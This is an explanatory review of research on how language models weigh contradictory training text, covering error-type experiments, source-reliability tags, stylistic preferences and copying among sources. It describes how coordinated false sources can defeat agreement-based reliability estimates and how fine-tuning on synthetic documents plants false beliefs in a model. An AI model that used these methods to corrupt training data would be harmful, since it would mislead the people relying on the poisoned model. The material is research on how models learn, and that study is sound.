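A group that coordinates its errors can cause this failure on purpose. In the example with ten questions and five sources, suppose three sources always give the same answers and agree to lie on four questions, while the other two are right on all ten. The three liars win every vote in the first round, so they match the majority on all ten questions and the honest sources match it on six. The ratios are therefore 11 for each liar and 1.4 for each honest source. In the second round, the liars' combined weight on a disputed question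 is 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331, against 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 for the honest pair. The 3–2 vote for each lie becomes odds of nearly 700 to 1, and further rounds don't change them.

Checking for copying helps only if dishonest sources hide it poorly. Suppose two dishonest sources answer ten questions, each with eleven possible answers. They give the same true answer to five questions and the same false answer to three, and deliberately disagree on the other two. With the figures above, someone who knew the truth would calculate odds of about 6,500 to 1 that the sources were dependent. A method that had accepted the false answers as true would count eight shared true answers and two disagreements, which favour independence by about 6 to 1.

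More documents from the same sources would not help, because a three-against-two split looks the same whether the three or the two are lying. Telling the cases apart requires information beyond who agrees with whom. Checking the four disputed answers directly would reverse the scores, giving each honest source a ratio of 11 and each liar 1.4. A record of who published first and who copied whom could also expose the coordination, but ordinary training text rarely includes one.

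## Experiments that train on contradictions with no sign of the source

When two internally consistent groups of documents contradict each other and carry no sign of their source, a model can't use consistency to tell which group is right. To test whether training favours the truth anyway, researchers can write the training text themselves. They make true and false answers equally common, leave out anything that identifies the author, and train a model from scratch. A model that only matches frequencies will give the true answer a probability of one half, so a higher probability would suggest that training itself favours the truth.

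Krestnikov first published the most direct test of this in March 2026. Three of the original claims failed new controls, and Krestnikov withdrew them in the current version, from November 2026.

### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Krestnikov used mathematics problems because software can generate and check the solutions. One problem is to expand and simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. In the correct solution, the expression expands to 6x + 15 − 4x and simplifies to 2x + 15. The training text also includes a wrong solution.

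Some corpora contain random errors, in which a plausible miscalculation replaces one step and gives, for example, 2x + 11. Others contain coherent errors, which come from applying one false rule to every problem of the same type. If the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, the bracket becomes 6x + 5 and the answer becomes 2x + 5.

The main corpus has 5,000 problems, each with a correct and a wrong solution. In a second corpus, which Krestnikov calls the standard one, each problem appears with only one solution, and half of the solutions are correct. The main experiments used models built like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in four sizes from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Krestnikov usually trained each size four times from different random starting points.

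### Measuring a preference for truth

An obvious test is pair accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. With random errors, the 86M model's pair accuracy was 87.4%, which looks like a strong preference for truth.

Most of this apparent preference arises because the errors are split among many forms. If half the training data gives the correct solution and the other half is split equally among ten wrong ones, a model that matches those frequencies will give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. Its pair accuracy will be 100%, even though it gives truth and error the same total probability. Comparing the sizes of the two probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the correct solution still gets 91% of the pair's combined probability.

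Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced. For a problem $x$ with correct solution $c$ and a set $E(x)$ of possible wrong solutions, the aggregate share is

$$S(x) = \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c \mid x) + \sum_{e \in E(x)} P(e \mid x)}$$

When half the training solutions are correct, frequency matching gives an aggregate share of 50% however many forms the errors take.

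| Possible wrong solutions | Probability of each | Correct solution's share against one of them | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 10% | 83% | 50% |
| 10 | 5% | 91% | 50% |

On this measure, the 86M model gave the correct solution 59.0% against random errors. The figure was 77.6% against only the one error that the corpus contained. The preference for truth is therefore 9 points above frequency matching, and the two pairwise measures made it look three to four times as large.

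### Random and coherent errors

The 9-point preference appeared again on the standard corpus, where the 86M-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.4% of the time. For smaller models, the results differed between the two corpora. On the standard corpus, the 12M model already showed the preference, giving the correct solution 57.6% of the time. On the main corpus, every model smaller than 86M gave it less than 50% of the time, and the 3.5M model only 18.6%.

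These low figures may reflect the small models' poor mathematics rather than a preference for falsehood. A model that hasn't learned the algebra spreads probability over many wrong solutions, and the aggregate share adds them all up. As a check, Krestnikov trained models on text with no errors, where the correct share should be 100%. In one such control the share was 99.7% at 86M parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5M. Because poor mathematics lowers the share, a share above 50% is still evidence of a preference for truth.

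In the main experiments, models of every size showed no preference for the truth when the errors were coherent. The correct solution's share on the main corpus was 43.5% to 48.8%. Most of the shortfall from 50% came from length, because the false rule's solutions were slightly shorter on average and shorter strings tend to get more probability. On the standard corpus, the share for solutions of equal length was 49.3% to 49.9%.

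When the errors are random, half the solutions in these corpora follow one set of rules and the other half follow none. That is strong evidence that the rules are right, so a reasoner learning mathematics from the corpora should do better than 59%. Krestnikov's model stayed much closer to the training frequencies than to what this evidence supports. Training loss is lowest when the model gives the correct solution a probability of 50%, but giving it 59% every time would raise the average loss on this choice only from 0.693 to 0.710, so training does little to push the model back to 50%.

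The same reasoner would do no better than 50% against a coherent error. The two rule systems are equally common and each is consistent, so the reasoner couldn't tell which is correct without outside knowledge.

In one variant, Krestnikov supplied some of that missing evidence by adding steps that check a result against another area of mathematics. In the smallest model, this raised pair accuracy against coherent errors from 47.2% to 70.9%. Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share for this variant, so the improvement may be partly an artefact.

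The difference between random and coherent errors also appeared when the models wrote their own solutions. When it always chose the most likely token, the 86M model solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. This gap could arise without any preference for truth, because random errors are split among different wrong answers.

### When one side is more common

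Krestnikov also varied the proportions of correct and false solutions. When the errors were coherent, models usually preferred whichever kind of solution was more common. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 53% of pairs when the two kinds were equally common. This rose to 72% when false solutions made up 60% of the corpus, 85% when they made up 70%, and 90% when they made up 80%.

These percentages are shares of problems, not probabilities. A perfect frequency matcher trained on a 40/60 corpus would give the false solution a 60% probability on every problem, and so would rank it higher in every pair. The 72% therefore means that the small model's probabilities varied from problem to problem and were higher for the true solution on 28% of them, not that training exaggerated the majority. Each problem here had only one possible wrong solution, so pair accuracy doesn't have the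 bias it has with random errors.

When errors were random, correct solutions kept their small advantage even when outnumbered. Krestnikov trained 86M-parameter models on one correct solution and either two or four wrong ones per problem. The correct solution's aggregate share was 44.9% with two wrong solutions and 36.1% with four, compared with the 33.3% and 20% expected from frequency matching. Part of this excess comes from differences in length, but the excess did not shrink as errors became more common.

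### The compression hypothesis

The title of Krestnikov's paper, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, comes from an appealing explanation of these results, based on the close relationship between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text probability $p$, the text can be stored in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model with lower loss also compresses better. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* argues that a model keeps only the information in its training data that helps with its objective, and reports that pretrained models come close to a theoretical limit on such compression.

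Correct algebra compresses well because a few rules generate every answer, while random errors have to be stored one by one. A model short of capacity might keep the rules and lose the random errors. Errors that follow a consistent false rule would survive, because a false rule can be as short as a true one. This would explain how training could favour true answers without any information about which answers are true.

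Krestnikov expressed the idea as the length of a two-part code:

$$L(T_1) + L(T_2) + L(\{z_i\}) + \sum_i L(a_i \mid T_{z_i})$$

Here $L$ is a length in bits, $T_1$ is the correct rule system, $T_2$ is the false one, $a_i$ is solution $i$, and $z_i$ records which system produced it. The first version of the paper claimed that models prefer the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe. Two experiments seemed to support this, but the aggregate share contradicted both.

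The first experiment used several false rules, with one chosen at random for each problem. Recording the choice among $N$ rules takes $\log_2 N$ bits per problem, or 3.3 bits for ten rules. In the smallest model, pair accuracy rose from 79% with two rules to 90% with ten, as the hypothesis predicted, but the aggregate share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. Adding rules had only split the false probability into smaller pieces.

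The second experiment made one false rule longer by giving it more constants to memorise. These are the results for the 86M model:

| Constants in the false rule | Correct share against the one error used | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
| 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

A longer false rule made the correct solution look better against one error but didn't increase the correct solution's share against all the errors together. Krestnikov also compressed the correct and wrong solutions with gzip, a common file-compression program. Across nine experimental conditions, models had higher pair accuracy where the correct solutions compressed better than the wrong ones. In the five conditions with several false rules, this relation was reversed for aggregate share, but five conditions are too few to establish that.

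The rule with one constant is an exception to the finding that models don't filter out coherent errors. It gave each problem a single false answer, yet the correct solution had more than half the probability at every size, from 55.6% at 86M to 63.0% at 12M. Consistency therefore doesn't always make a false answer as probable as the correct one. Unlike the false rules in the main experiments, this one left the rest of the derivation correct, but Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference in results.

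Krestnikov withdrew the claimed link to description length, as well as the claims that coherent errors push models below chance and that the preference for truth exists at every model size. Compression may still explain why random errors do worse than coherent ones, but none of the experiments isolates it as the cause.

### Errors that the model can predict

A further test suggests that the model's ability to predict the error is what matters. The test used multiplication problems with about 17 possible wrong answers each and always compared the correct answer with all of them. It varied only how the wrong answer in the corpus was chosen.

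In one condition, the wrong answers were chosen at random. In another, a fixed lookup table set how much to add to the correct answer, based on the last digit of one number in the problem. If the lookup table's entry for 4 is 7, for example, a corpus using the first number's last digit would give 14 × 6 as 91 instead of 84. A model can learn this pattern and predict the wrong answer to a problem it has never seen. Krestnikov tested models with up to 3.08 billion parameters that used the design of Qwen3, an open model family. The results table gives the correct answer's aggregate share, for answers of equal length.

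| Wrong answers in the corpus | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| From one false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Chosen by one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

Frequency matching would give between 50% and 51.3% in the first three rows. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share rose to between 47.6% and 49.2%. When it depended on every number in the problem, the models never learned the pattern, and the share was between 53.2% and 56.1%, about the same as for random errors. That choice also followed a fixed formula, so a regularity helped the false answers only if the model could learn it.

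The shares of about 44% don't show that the models preferred the predictable falsehood. The correct answer still had about 65% of the probability at 474M when compared with only the wrong answer that the corpus would have used. The two averages imply that the model gave roughly 43% to the correct answer, 24% to that wrong answer and 33% to wrong answers that the pattern excludes. A model that had fully learned the pattern would have given no probability to the excluded answers. The low share could reflect a shift towards the false system or just lower confidence in the correct answer. The random and digit-based corpora also contained different problems, and Krestnikov can't separate the explanations with the saved data.

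Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, and the billion-parameter models were trained on less than half of the training text. The preference may also depend on the model's design. A GPT-2-style model with 413M parameters gave the correct answer 51.2% of the time against random errors, too close to 50% to count as a preference, while a Qwen3-style model of about the same size gave it 56.8% of the time.

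Ordinary prose is harder to test because nobody can list all the ways to get a sentence wrong. Krestnikov tried by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs. Paragraphs with one replaceable name had an average of 2,764 possible false versions, and even a model trained on unaltered text gave the true version at most 5.6% of the total probability. The measure therefore can't show how models handle random errors in prose. When each name always had the same replacement, pair accuracy was between 45.9% and 48.7%, so the models didn't favour the truth in that setting either. The study has one author and its controlled results come from formal mathematics, so it is weaker evidence about how models learn history or medicine.

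### How scattered errors cancel out

Even without a preference for truth, a model can be more accurate than its sources if their errors are spread across different wrong answers. *Transcendence* (2024) proved this for a single source that gives a random answer some fraction of the time and a correct one otherwise. Lowering the temperature, a setting used when picking an answer from the model's probabilities, exaggerates the differences between them. At a low enough temperature, the model outperforms its source.

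Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea with invented facts. They simulated sources that each knew a fixed fraction of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on what the sources wrote. With 100 sources that were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely token. When it sampled in proportion to its probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of the sources. The model had learned roughly how often each answer appeared in training, and it did better than the sources when it chose the most common answer.

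Abreu and colleagues point out that relying on the most frequent claim fails when sources share a misconception, but they found that a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose one source is right about 90% of the facts in a field and another about 10%, and the probability that each source writes about a given fact equals that source's accuracy. Out of 100 facts, the first source writes about 90, of which it gets 81 right, and the second writes about 10, of which it gets one right. The combined text is then 82% correct, compared with 50% if both wrote equally often. Frequency can therefore indicate reliability even when nothing identifies the source, but only if less knowledgeable people write less.

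Errors can also share a cause when models write the training text. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), small models trained on their own solutions to gradually harder problems. On multiplication they often left out intermediate steps, and after seven rounds they got only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit problems right. Results improved when the training data included only solutions that at least four of five separately trained models agreed on, and accuracy came close to 100% when unusually short solutions were also removed. A mistake shared by at least four of the models would still have passed the agreement test.

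In these experiments, nothing earlier in the text shows whether the next answer will be correct. When errors come in clusters, a model can learn to recognise them. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, some of them corrupted, learned a "mode switch" between correct and corrupted text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* later showed how such a distinction can form in a one-layer model when true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. The model first memorised facts in a few training steps. Over a much longer period, it developed an internal signal separating true statements from false ones, which lowered its loss on the text that followed. Such a signal would not have lowered the loss in this way on Krestnikov's corpora, because a correct solution to one problem gave no clue about the solution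 to the next.

### Repetition, noise and rare facts

Contradictions within a single document can also change how much a model relies on its context. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained eight-layer models from scratch on short biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a birthplace, a university and a subject of study. The researchers then tested conflicts between context and memory by changing these details in the prompt.

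When each document mentioned a person only once, the models learned to recall the person's details but not to read them from the prompt. They learned both skills when documents gave each person's details twice in different words. The models trained on repeated details followed the prompt when it contradicted what they remembered, even though they gave the remembered answer an average probability of 0.998 without it. In training, the two mentions had always agreed, so copying the first had always given the right answer.

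Kim and colleagues then replaced 1% of the details in the first mention with random values. As training went on, the models shifted from following the prompt to following their parametric memory. This shift matches the Bayesian rule. A first mention was now right 99% of the time, while the models gave the correct remembered answer a probability of 0.997. If we treat that probability as the reliability of memory, the odds in a disagreement are about 3.4 to 1 that memory is right (0.997 × 0.01 against 0.003 × 0.99).

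However, the models also applied this lesson to people who had never appeared in training. The models had no facts about them to recall and should have used the prompt, but by the end of training they did so correctly only 31.5% of the time. With 10% of first mentions altered, the figure was 14.1%.

Making some people much more common than others largely prevented this. Kim and colleagues used a Zipfian distribution, in which the tenth most common person appears a tenth as often as the most common one. The training data then kept including people the models hadn't memorized well, so the models still had to use the context. With 1% of first mentions altered, the Zipfian distribution raised accuracy on new people from 31.5% to 84.0%. In conflicts, the models came to favor what they had memorized for the most common 5% of people and the prompt for the rarest 5%.

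Uneven frequencies alone were not enough to make the models favor memory. For people who appeared often in training, models trained on error-free documents followed memory in 19.5% of conflicts, compared with 97.0% for models trained with 1% of first mentions altered. The models therefore weighed memory against context partly by how reliable each had been in training. They could do this without source marks because the prompt is already separate from the weights, whereas two contradictory training documents both end up in the weights.

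Kim and colleagues saw a similar sequence in checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia and Olmo, two families of models trained on real text. The models first learned to use information in the prompt, then shifted towards relying on memory. This supports the laboratory result but doesn't show that the same features of the data caused the shift.

Frequency has less effect when a model can't store the facts. When Kim and colleagues used 100,000 or 200,000 people instead of 50,000, their models never developed reliable recall and depended on the prompt. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* found that when biographies are mixed with web text, memorisation can jump abruptly at a critical model size, below which a model memorises very few biographies. A similar jump can occur as the proportion of biographies in the mix rises. A model below either threshold may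 retain neither side of a contradiction about an obscure person, even if one side was more common.

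## Experiments that mark the source of each training text

Krestnikov's corpora did not identify who wrote each solution. If each text carries a source mark, a model can learn which claims belong to which source. Suppose one newspaper's articles say that a bridge opened in 1931 and another's say 1932. The model could learn to give each paper's year when continuing that paper's articles, but it would still have to choose a year when a user asks about the bridge without naming a paper. A careful reader would trust the paper that had more often been right about other things. Researchers have tested whether ordinary next-token training leads a model to do the same.

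Ordinary pretraining text usually lacks marks that identify its source. *The SMeL Test* (2025) adds that models often don't see several documents together, which makes sources harder to compare. The experiments therefore either add marks to the text or control its style.

### Two invented news sources

*Taken out of context* (2023) reports an early test on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The training text described 60 invented chatbots, each in two conflicting ways, one headed "TechNews" and the other "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included descriptions with no source, which matched one of the two. The share that matched TechNews was the measure of its reliability. After training, the model had to say what the other 20 chatbots did.

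| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 had learned which source was more reliable and applied this to chatbots about which it had no other evidence. The scores are weaker evidence of how strongly it favored TechNews. At 75% reliability, a model that answered in proportion to the evidence would match TechNews 75% of the time. GPT-3 scored 92%, but its written answers don't show the probability it gave each description. A model that gave TechNews's description a probability of only 60% could also score that high by usually writing its most likely answer.

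All the text went into a single training run, so the model learned about the sources and the 20 test chatbots at the same time. Testing whether a source's record changes what a model learns from new text requires two separate training stages.

### A reliable tag and an unreliable one

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. Their main model, Pythia 2.8B, has 2.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They took the names of 4,000 famous people from a database and replaced each with a meaningless alias, such as "xyz".

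The training text had two kinds of document. A question-answer pair gave a fact about an alias, for example that xyz was a queen. A definition linked an alias to a person's name, in the form "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word was a tag, a random six-character string that represented a source. Definitions and questions were always in separate documents, so the model could connect them only through its weights.

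One tag was reliable, so the definitions it marked always matched the question-answer pairs. The other was unreliable, so if a definition with that tag identified "abc" as Socrates, all the answers about abc were wrong for Socrates.

| Stage | Tag | Do the definitions fit the answers? | Question-answer pairs in training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | Yes | Yes | 1,000 |
| 1 | Unreliable | No | Yes | 1,000 |
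| 2 | Reliable | Yes | No | 320 |
| 2 | Unreliable | Yes | No | 320 |
| 2 | Never seen before | Yes | No | 320 |

Comparison groups made up the rest of the 4,000. After the first stage, the model answered new questions about an alias better if it had read a reliable definition than if it had read none, and slightly worse if it had read an unreliable one. The model could show this pattern without having learned anything about sources, because a true definition of xyz gives the same information as the answers about xyz, while a false definition conflicts with them.

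The second stage rules out that explanation. It contained only definitions, and these used new aliases for people who had not appeared in the first stage. Every definition matched the answers to the later test questions, whichever tag it carried. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random strings with no prior meaning as tags, assigned people to groups at random, and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds, each with its own tags, aliases and groups. The model could therefore treat the new definitions differently only because of how accurate each tag's definitions had been in the first stage.

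The model answered questions about the new people more accurately when their definitions carried the reliable tag. The second stage included no questions, so nothing in it rewarded this difference. The training loss was also essentially the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to reproduce them equally well but made more use of the reliably tagged ones when it answered questions. The first stage had therefore changed how new text affected the model.

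Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. Researchers usually design special algorithms to produce it, but here it came from ordinary training. The effect was small but consistent across random seeds. It was larger in relative terms when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model answered those questions less accurately overall.

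### What strengthens the effect

Real sources are seldom always right or always wrong, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often the good tag's definitions were true and made the bad tag's definitions false equally often. When both tags were right half the time, the model treated them the same. As the tags became more informative, the model treated them more differently.

When the tags were 95% reliable, however, the model relied on them too much. A few definitions with the good tag were now false, and a few with the bad tag were true. When asked whom an alias stood for, the model was more likely to repeat a false definition with the good tag than a true one with the bad tag. It did this even though the training text included five answers about each alias that fitted the true definitions and contradicted the false ones. A Bayesian would start with odds of 19 to 1 that a definition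 with the good tag was true, but would reject it after seeing that all five answers were false of the person it named.

Other changes to the experiment also affected the gap:

- Larger Pythia models showed more of it, and it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. This may be partly because the task requires knowing, for example, that Socrates didn't live in the UK. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B, GPT-Neo and T5-3B.
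- Larger batches weakened it. A batch is the set of documents that a model processes before each change to its weights. When one batch held nearly the whole dataset, the effect all but vanished, though the model also did worse on everything else.
- Word order could remove it. On the direct question about names, the effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, after both the tag and the alias.

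The last result follows partly from next-token prediction, since a tag at the end of a definition can't affect the prediction of a name that comes before it. The alias has to come before the name because of the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". This suggests that putting a source's name at the top of a newspaper article would help more than putting it at the bottom.

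The effect doesn't require pretraining on real text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a weak but statistically clear effect in a small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, where aliases stood for integers from 0 to 99. They also found it in an image-recognition network trained on grids of handwritten digits, where a pattern of pixels served as the tag.

One result remains unexplained. On the direct question about names, the model did better with definitions under the tag it had never seen than with those under the reliable tag, even though the reliable tag had a perfect record. The model may therefore be discounting the unreliable tag more than it is favoring the reliable one. That would explain the gap between the two familiar tags, but not why the reliable tag fell behind the new one. When the researchers trained a model on the data from both stages at once, the reliable tag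 came out ahead.

### Why a tag might change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two hypotheses, which could both be true. The first concerns gradients. The gradient of a text's loss shows how a small change in each weight would raise or lower that loss, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. Let $g_d$ be the gradient for a definition and $g_q$ the gradient for a question about the same alias. A training step of size $\eta$ on the definition lowers the loss on the question by about

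$$\eta \, (g_d \cdot g_q)$$

Training on a definition helps the model answer the question if the gradients for the definition and the question point in similar directions, and has no effect if they are at right angles. In the first stage, this alignment is useful for reliable definitions and harmful for unreliable ones. The hypothesis is that training moves the model's weights to where definitions with the reliable tag have better-aligned gradients, so that training on new definitions with the same tag helps more with questions about them.

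The researchers measured the alignment for the second-stage people before the model had trained on any of them, and it was indeed higher under the reliable tag. Earlier theoretical work had found that training in small batches favours regions where gradients from different batches agree, which would explain the effect of batch size. But large batches harmed the model's performance in general, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't consider the cause of the alignment settled.

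The second hypothesis, selective retrieval, concerns how the model retrieves definitions when it answers. The model may store definitions in slightly different places depending on their tags, and learn in the first stage to retrieve from the place that holds the reliable ones. It would then store new definitions with the reliable tag in the same place and retrieve them more easily.

To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to identify the tag on an alias's definition while the model processed a question about that alias. With the usual word order, the probe failed and couldn't even detect whether the alias had a definition. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The model therefore probably doesn't check a definition's tag when it answers, at least with the usual order. It could still read only from the place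 where reliable definitions are stored, which would contain noise for every other alias.

Models keep some record of when they learned a fact. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of aliases, one after another. A linear probe could distinguish aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy. After further training to name the set an alias came from, the model was right for about 80% of the aliases left out of that training. The experiment did not test whether the model also records who stated a fact, or whether it uses the order of training to resolve contradictions.

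A simpler description is that the model learns to read the two tags as something like "is" and "isn't". Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried the literal words "is" and "is not" as tags. Definitions with "is" led to better answers to direct questions about names, but not to questions about attributes such as the person's country. They find this description helpful but doubt that anyone could have predicted their results from it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives a related account, in which the model infers a source's reliability because that reliability explains the answers in the training text.

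### Newspapers, novels and spelling mistakes

Without tags, a model has to go by style and content. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether models already favour some styles. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting versions of their birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. Five biographies gave one version in one style, and five gave the other version in a different style. GPT-4 helped to write the templates. One account of a person's birth might read like a newspaper report, while the conflicting account might begin "Once upon a time".

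Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on all ten biographies of each person. They then compared the probabilities that it gave to short statements of the conflicting details. Their preference score for style A over style B is the share of $N$ statement pairs in which A's version is more probable:

$$\Pr(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[p(s_A) > p(s_B)\right]$$

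Both styles had the same number of biographies, so a model with no preference would score about 50%.

| Comparison | All details | Birth date | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers over novels | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Scientific reports over novels | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Newspapers over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Good over poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |
| Scientific reports over social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3% |
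| Newspapers over scientific reports | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| Social media over novels | 50.2% | 52.9% | 45.8% |

The model favoured formal and correctly spelled text, but mostly for birth dates. For employers, most of the preferences were slight. Like Krestnikov's pair accuracy, the scores measure how often the model preferred one source to the other, not how strongly. Someone who considered newspapers even slightly more reliable than novels, and had no other evidence, would side with the newspaper every time and score 100%. Llama 2 sided with the novel in more than a third of cases, so style was only one of the things that influenced it.

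The short test statements sounded more like newspapers than novels, which might have caused the preference, so Li and colleagues rewrote them in the style of a novel. The model still favored the newspaper version 64.8% of the time. In a separate test without contradictions, the model also learned details faster from newspaper and scientific prose.

Larger Pythia models preferred newspapers over social media more strongly, and Pythia 6.9B scored 77.3%. Two Chinese models, tested on Chinese biographies, scored 57.2% and 60.1%. All of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026. More recent tests of released models find preferences among sources named in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that models prefer governments to newspapers and newspapers to individuals. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) finds that strong preferences are similar across models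 and suggests that shared web training data may be the reason.

### Agreement with other texts

According to Li and colleagues' consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis, a model learns during training which features of a text go with agreement between that text and others. When texts contradict each other, the model learns more from those with these features. It would therefore favor newspapers over novels, because newspapers' claims more often match the rest of the training text.

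To test this, the researchers invented two groups of newspaper names, so that the model would have no existing preference between them, and began each marked biography with "According to" and one of the names. For some people, the training text included a biography from group A, a conflicting one from group B, and several unmarked biographies that agreed with one or the other. For the test people, it included only the two conflicting biographies. If the model favoured group A's version of a test person, it must have learned to do so from the other people's biographies.

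When the unmarked biographies supported both groups equally, the preference score on the test people was close to 50%. The score rose as more of the biographies supported group A. At a ratio of nine to one in favor of group A, it climbed for about ten passes through the training data and then levelled off.

A second version used one newspaper, *Global News*, and marked the groups only by volume number, below 1,000 for group A and above 1,000 for group B. The model learned this preference too. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can use relations such as comparisons between numbers. But the larger numbers all have more digits than the smaller ones, so the model could have distinguished the groups by length.

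When the newspaper's name came at the beginning, the model came to represent names from the same group similarly, but it did not separate the groups when the name came at the end. This fits the word-order result for tags, since a name at the end comes too late to affect how the model learns the biography.

Li and colleagues then tried to undo the preference for newspapers over novels. They added unmarked biographies that supported both styles equally, and the preference disappeared. When the novels agreed with a nine-to-one majority, the model came to prefer novels. Agreement with other texts can therefore override a preference from pretraining. Such agreement may also have created the preference for newspapers, but the researchers could not afford to test this by changing the pretraining data. A model might favour newspaper prose for other reasons.

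### Credible names without a track record

Later work has tested whether credible-looking sources matter when a larger model learns a false claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that all supported one falsehood, for example that cakes bake at 450°F. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claim to well-known people and institutions, to plausible fictional ones, or to nobody in particular. The model learned the falsehood equally well in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened this learning on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the language may not have been the cause.

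Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This reduced belief in blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. When asked, the models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy, but they did not apply this ability to what they learned.

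These results don't contradict the two 2024 experiments, because the conditions were different. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, each tag had a track record that the model could learn from a thousand people. In Li and colleagues' experiment, style determined which version the model favored when five biographies conflicted with five others. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, the new documents all agreed with each other, and nothing in the fine-tuning text showed that the famous institutions were usually right or that the notices were accurate. Still, if pretraining had taught the model to learn much more from reputable institutions, changing the names should have made some difference.

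### Agreement is not reliability

A model can learn a source's reliability quite precisely if its training shows when the source was right. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) describes small transformers trained from scratch to predict numbers, sometimes with the help of a description of the pattern. Some of these networks were trained with descriptions that were relevant 90% of the time, and they gave a description a weight of about 0.88, where a Bayesian would use 0.9. They kept that weight in a test where every description was relevant, because nothing in a description showed that descriptions were now relevant more often. In that test, the networks got only 60% of the possible benefit, by the paper's measure of how useful the descriptions were.

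Those networks could compare the descriptions with the numbers they had to predict, but a model that learns from documents can only compare the documents with each other. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, a tag was "reliable" if its definitions matched the question-answer pairs. If the answers had been wrong, the same training would have led the model to favour the tag whose definitions matched those answers. Li and colleagues' newspapers described invented people, so there were no facts to match. In both experiments, the models learned which source agreed with the other training text.

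Dawid and Skene's method estimates a source's reliability solely from its agreement with other texts. This works well when the other texts are mostly right and their writers worked independently. When writers copy each other, agreement is no longer a good guide to reliability. Suppose two newspapers disagree about a person, and there are two possible answers. Nine unmarked texts support newspaper A and one supports newspaper B. Every writer, including those at the newspapers, is right 60% of the time.

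| Origin of the nine texts that support A | Share of texts on A's side | Odds that A is right | Probability that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent writers | 83% | 25.6 to 1 | 96% |
| Copies of one independent writer | 83% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Copies of newspaper A | 83% | 1 to 1.5 | 40% |

If the nine writers are independent, A's side has eight more reports than B's, each worth a factor of 1.5. If the nine are copies of one writer, that writer and the single supporter of B cancel out. If they are copies of newspaper A, they add nothing, and only B has independent support. The text contains ten statements of A's version and two of B's in every case, so a model that learns from agreement would favour A equally in all three.

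Li and colleagues' supporting biographies were closest to the second row. They put one invented record into several differently worded templates, so the biographies were copies of one another in different words. This copying would have been hard to detect from the training text, because nine accurate writers who consulted the same records would also give identical details, and the text didn't include mistakes that only copying would explain. Neither Li and colleagues nor Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how independent the supporting texts were, so their results give no reason to think that the models would give less weight to copies.

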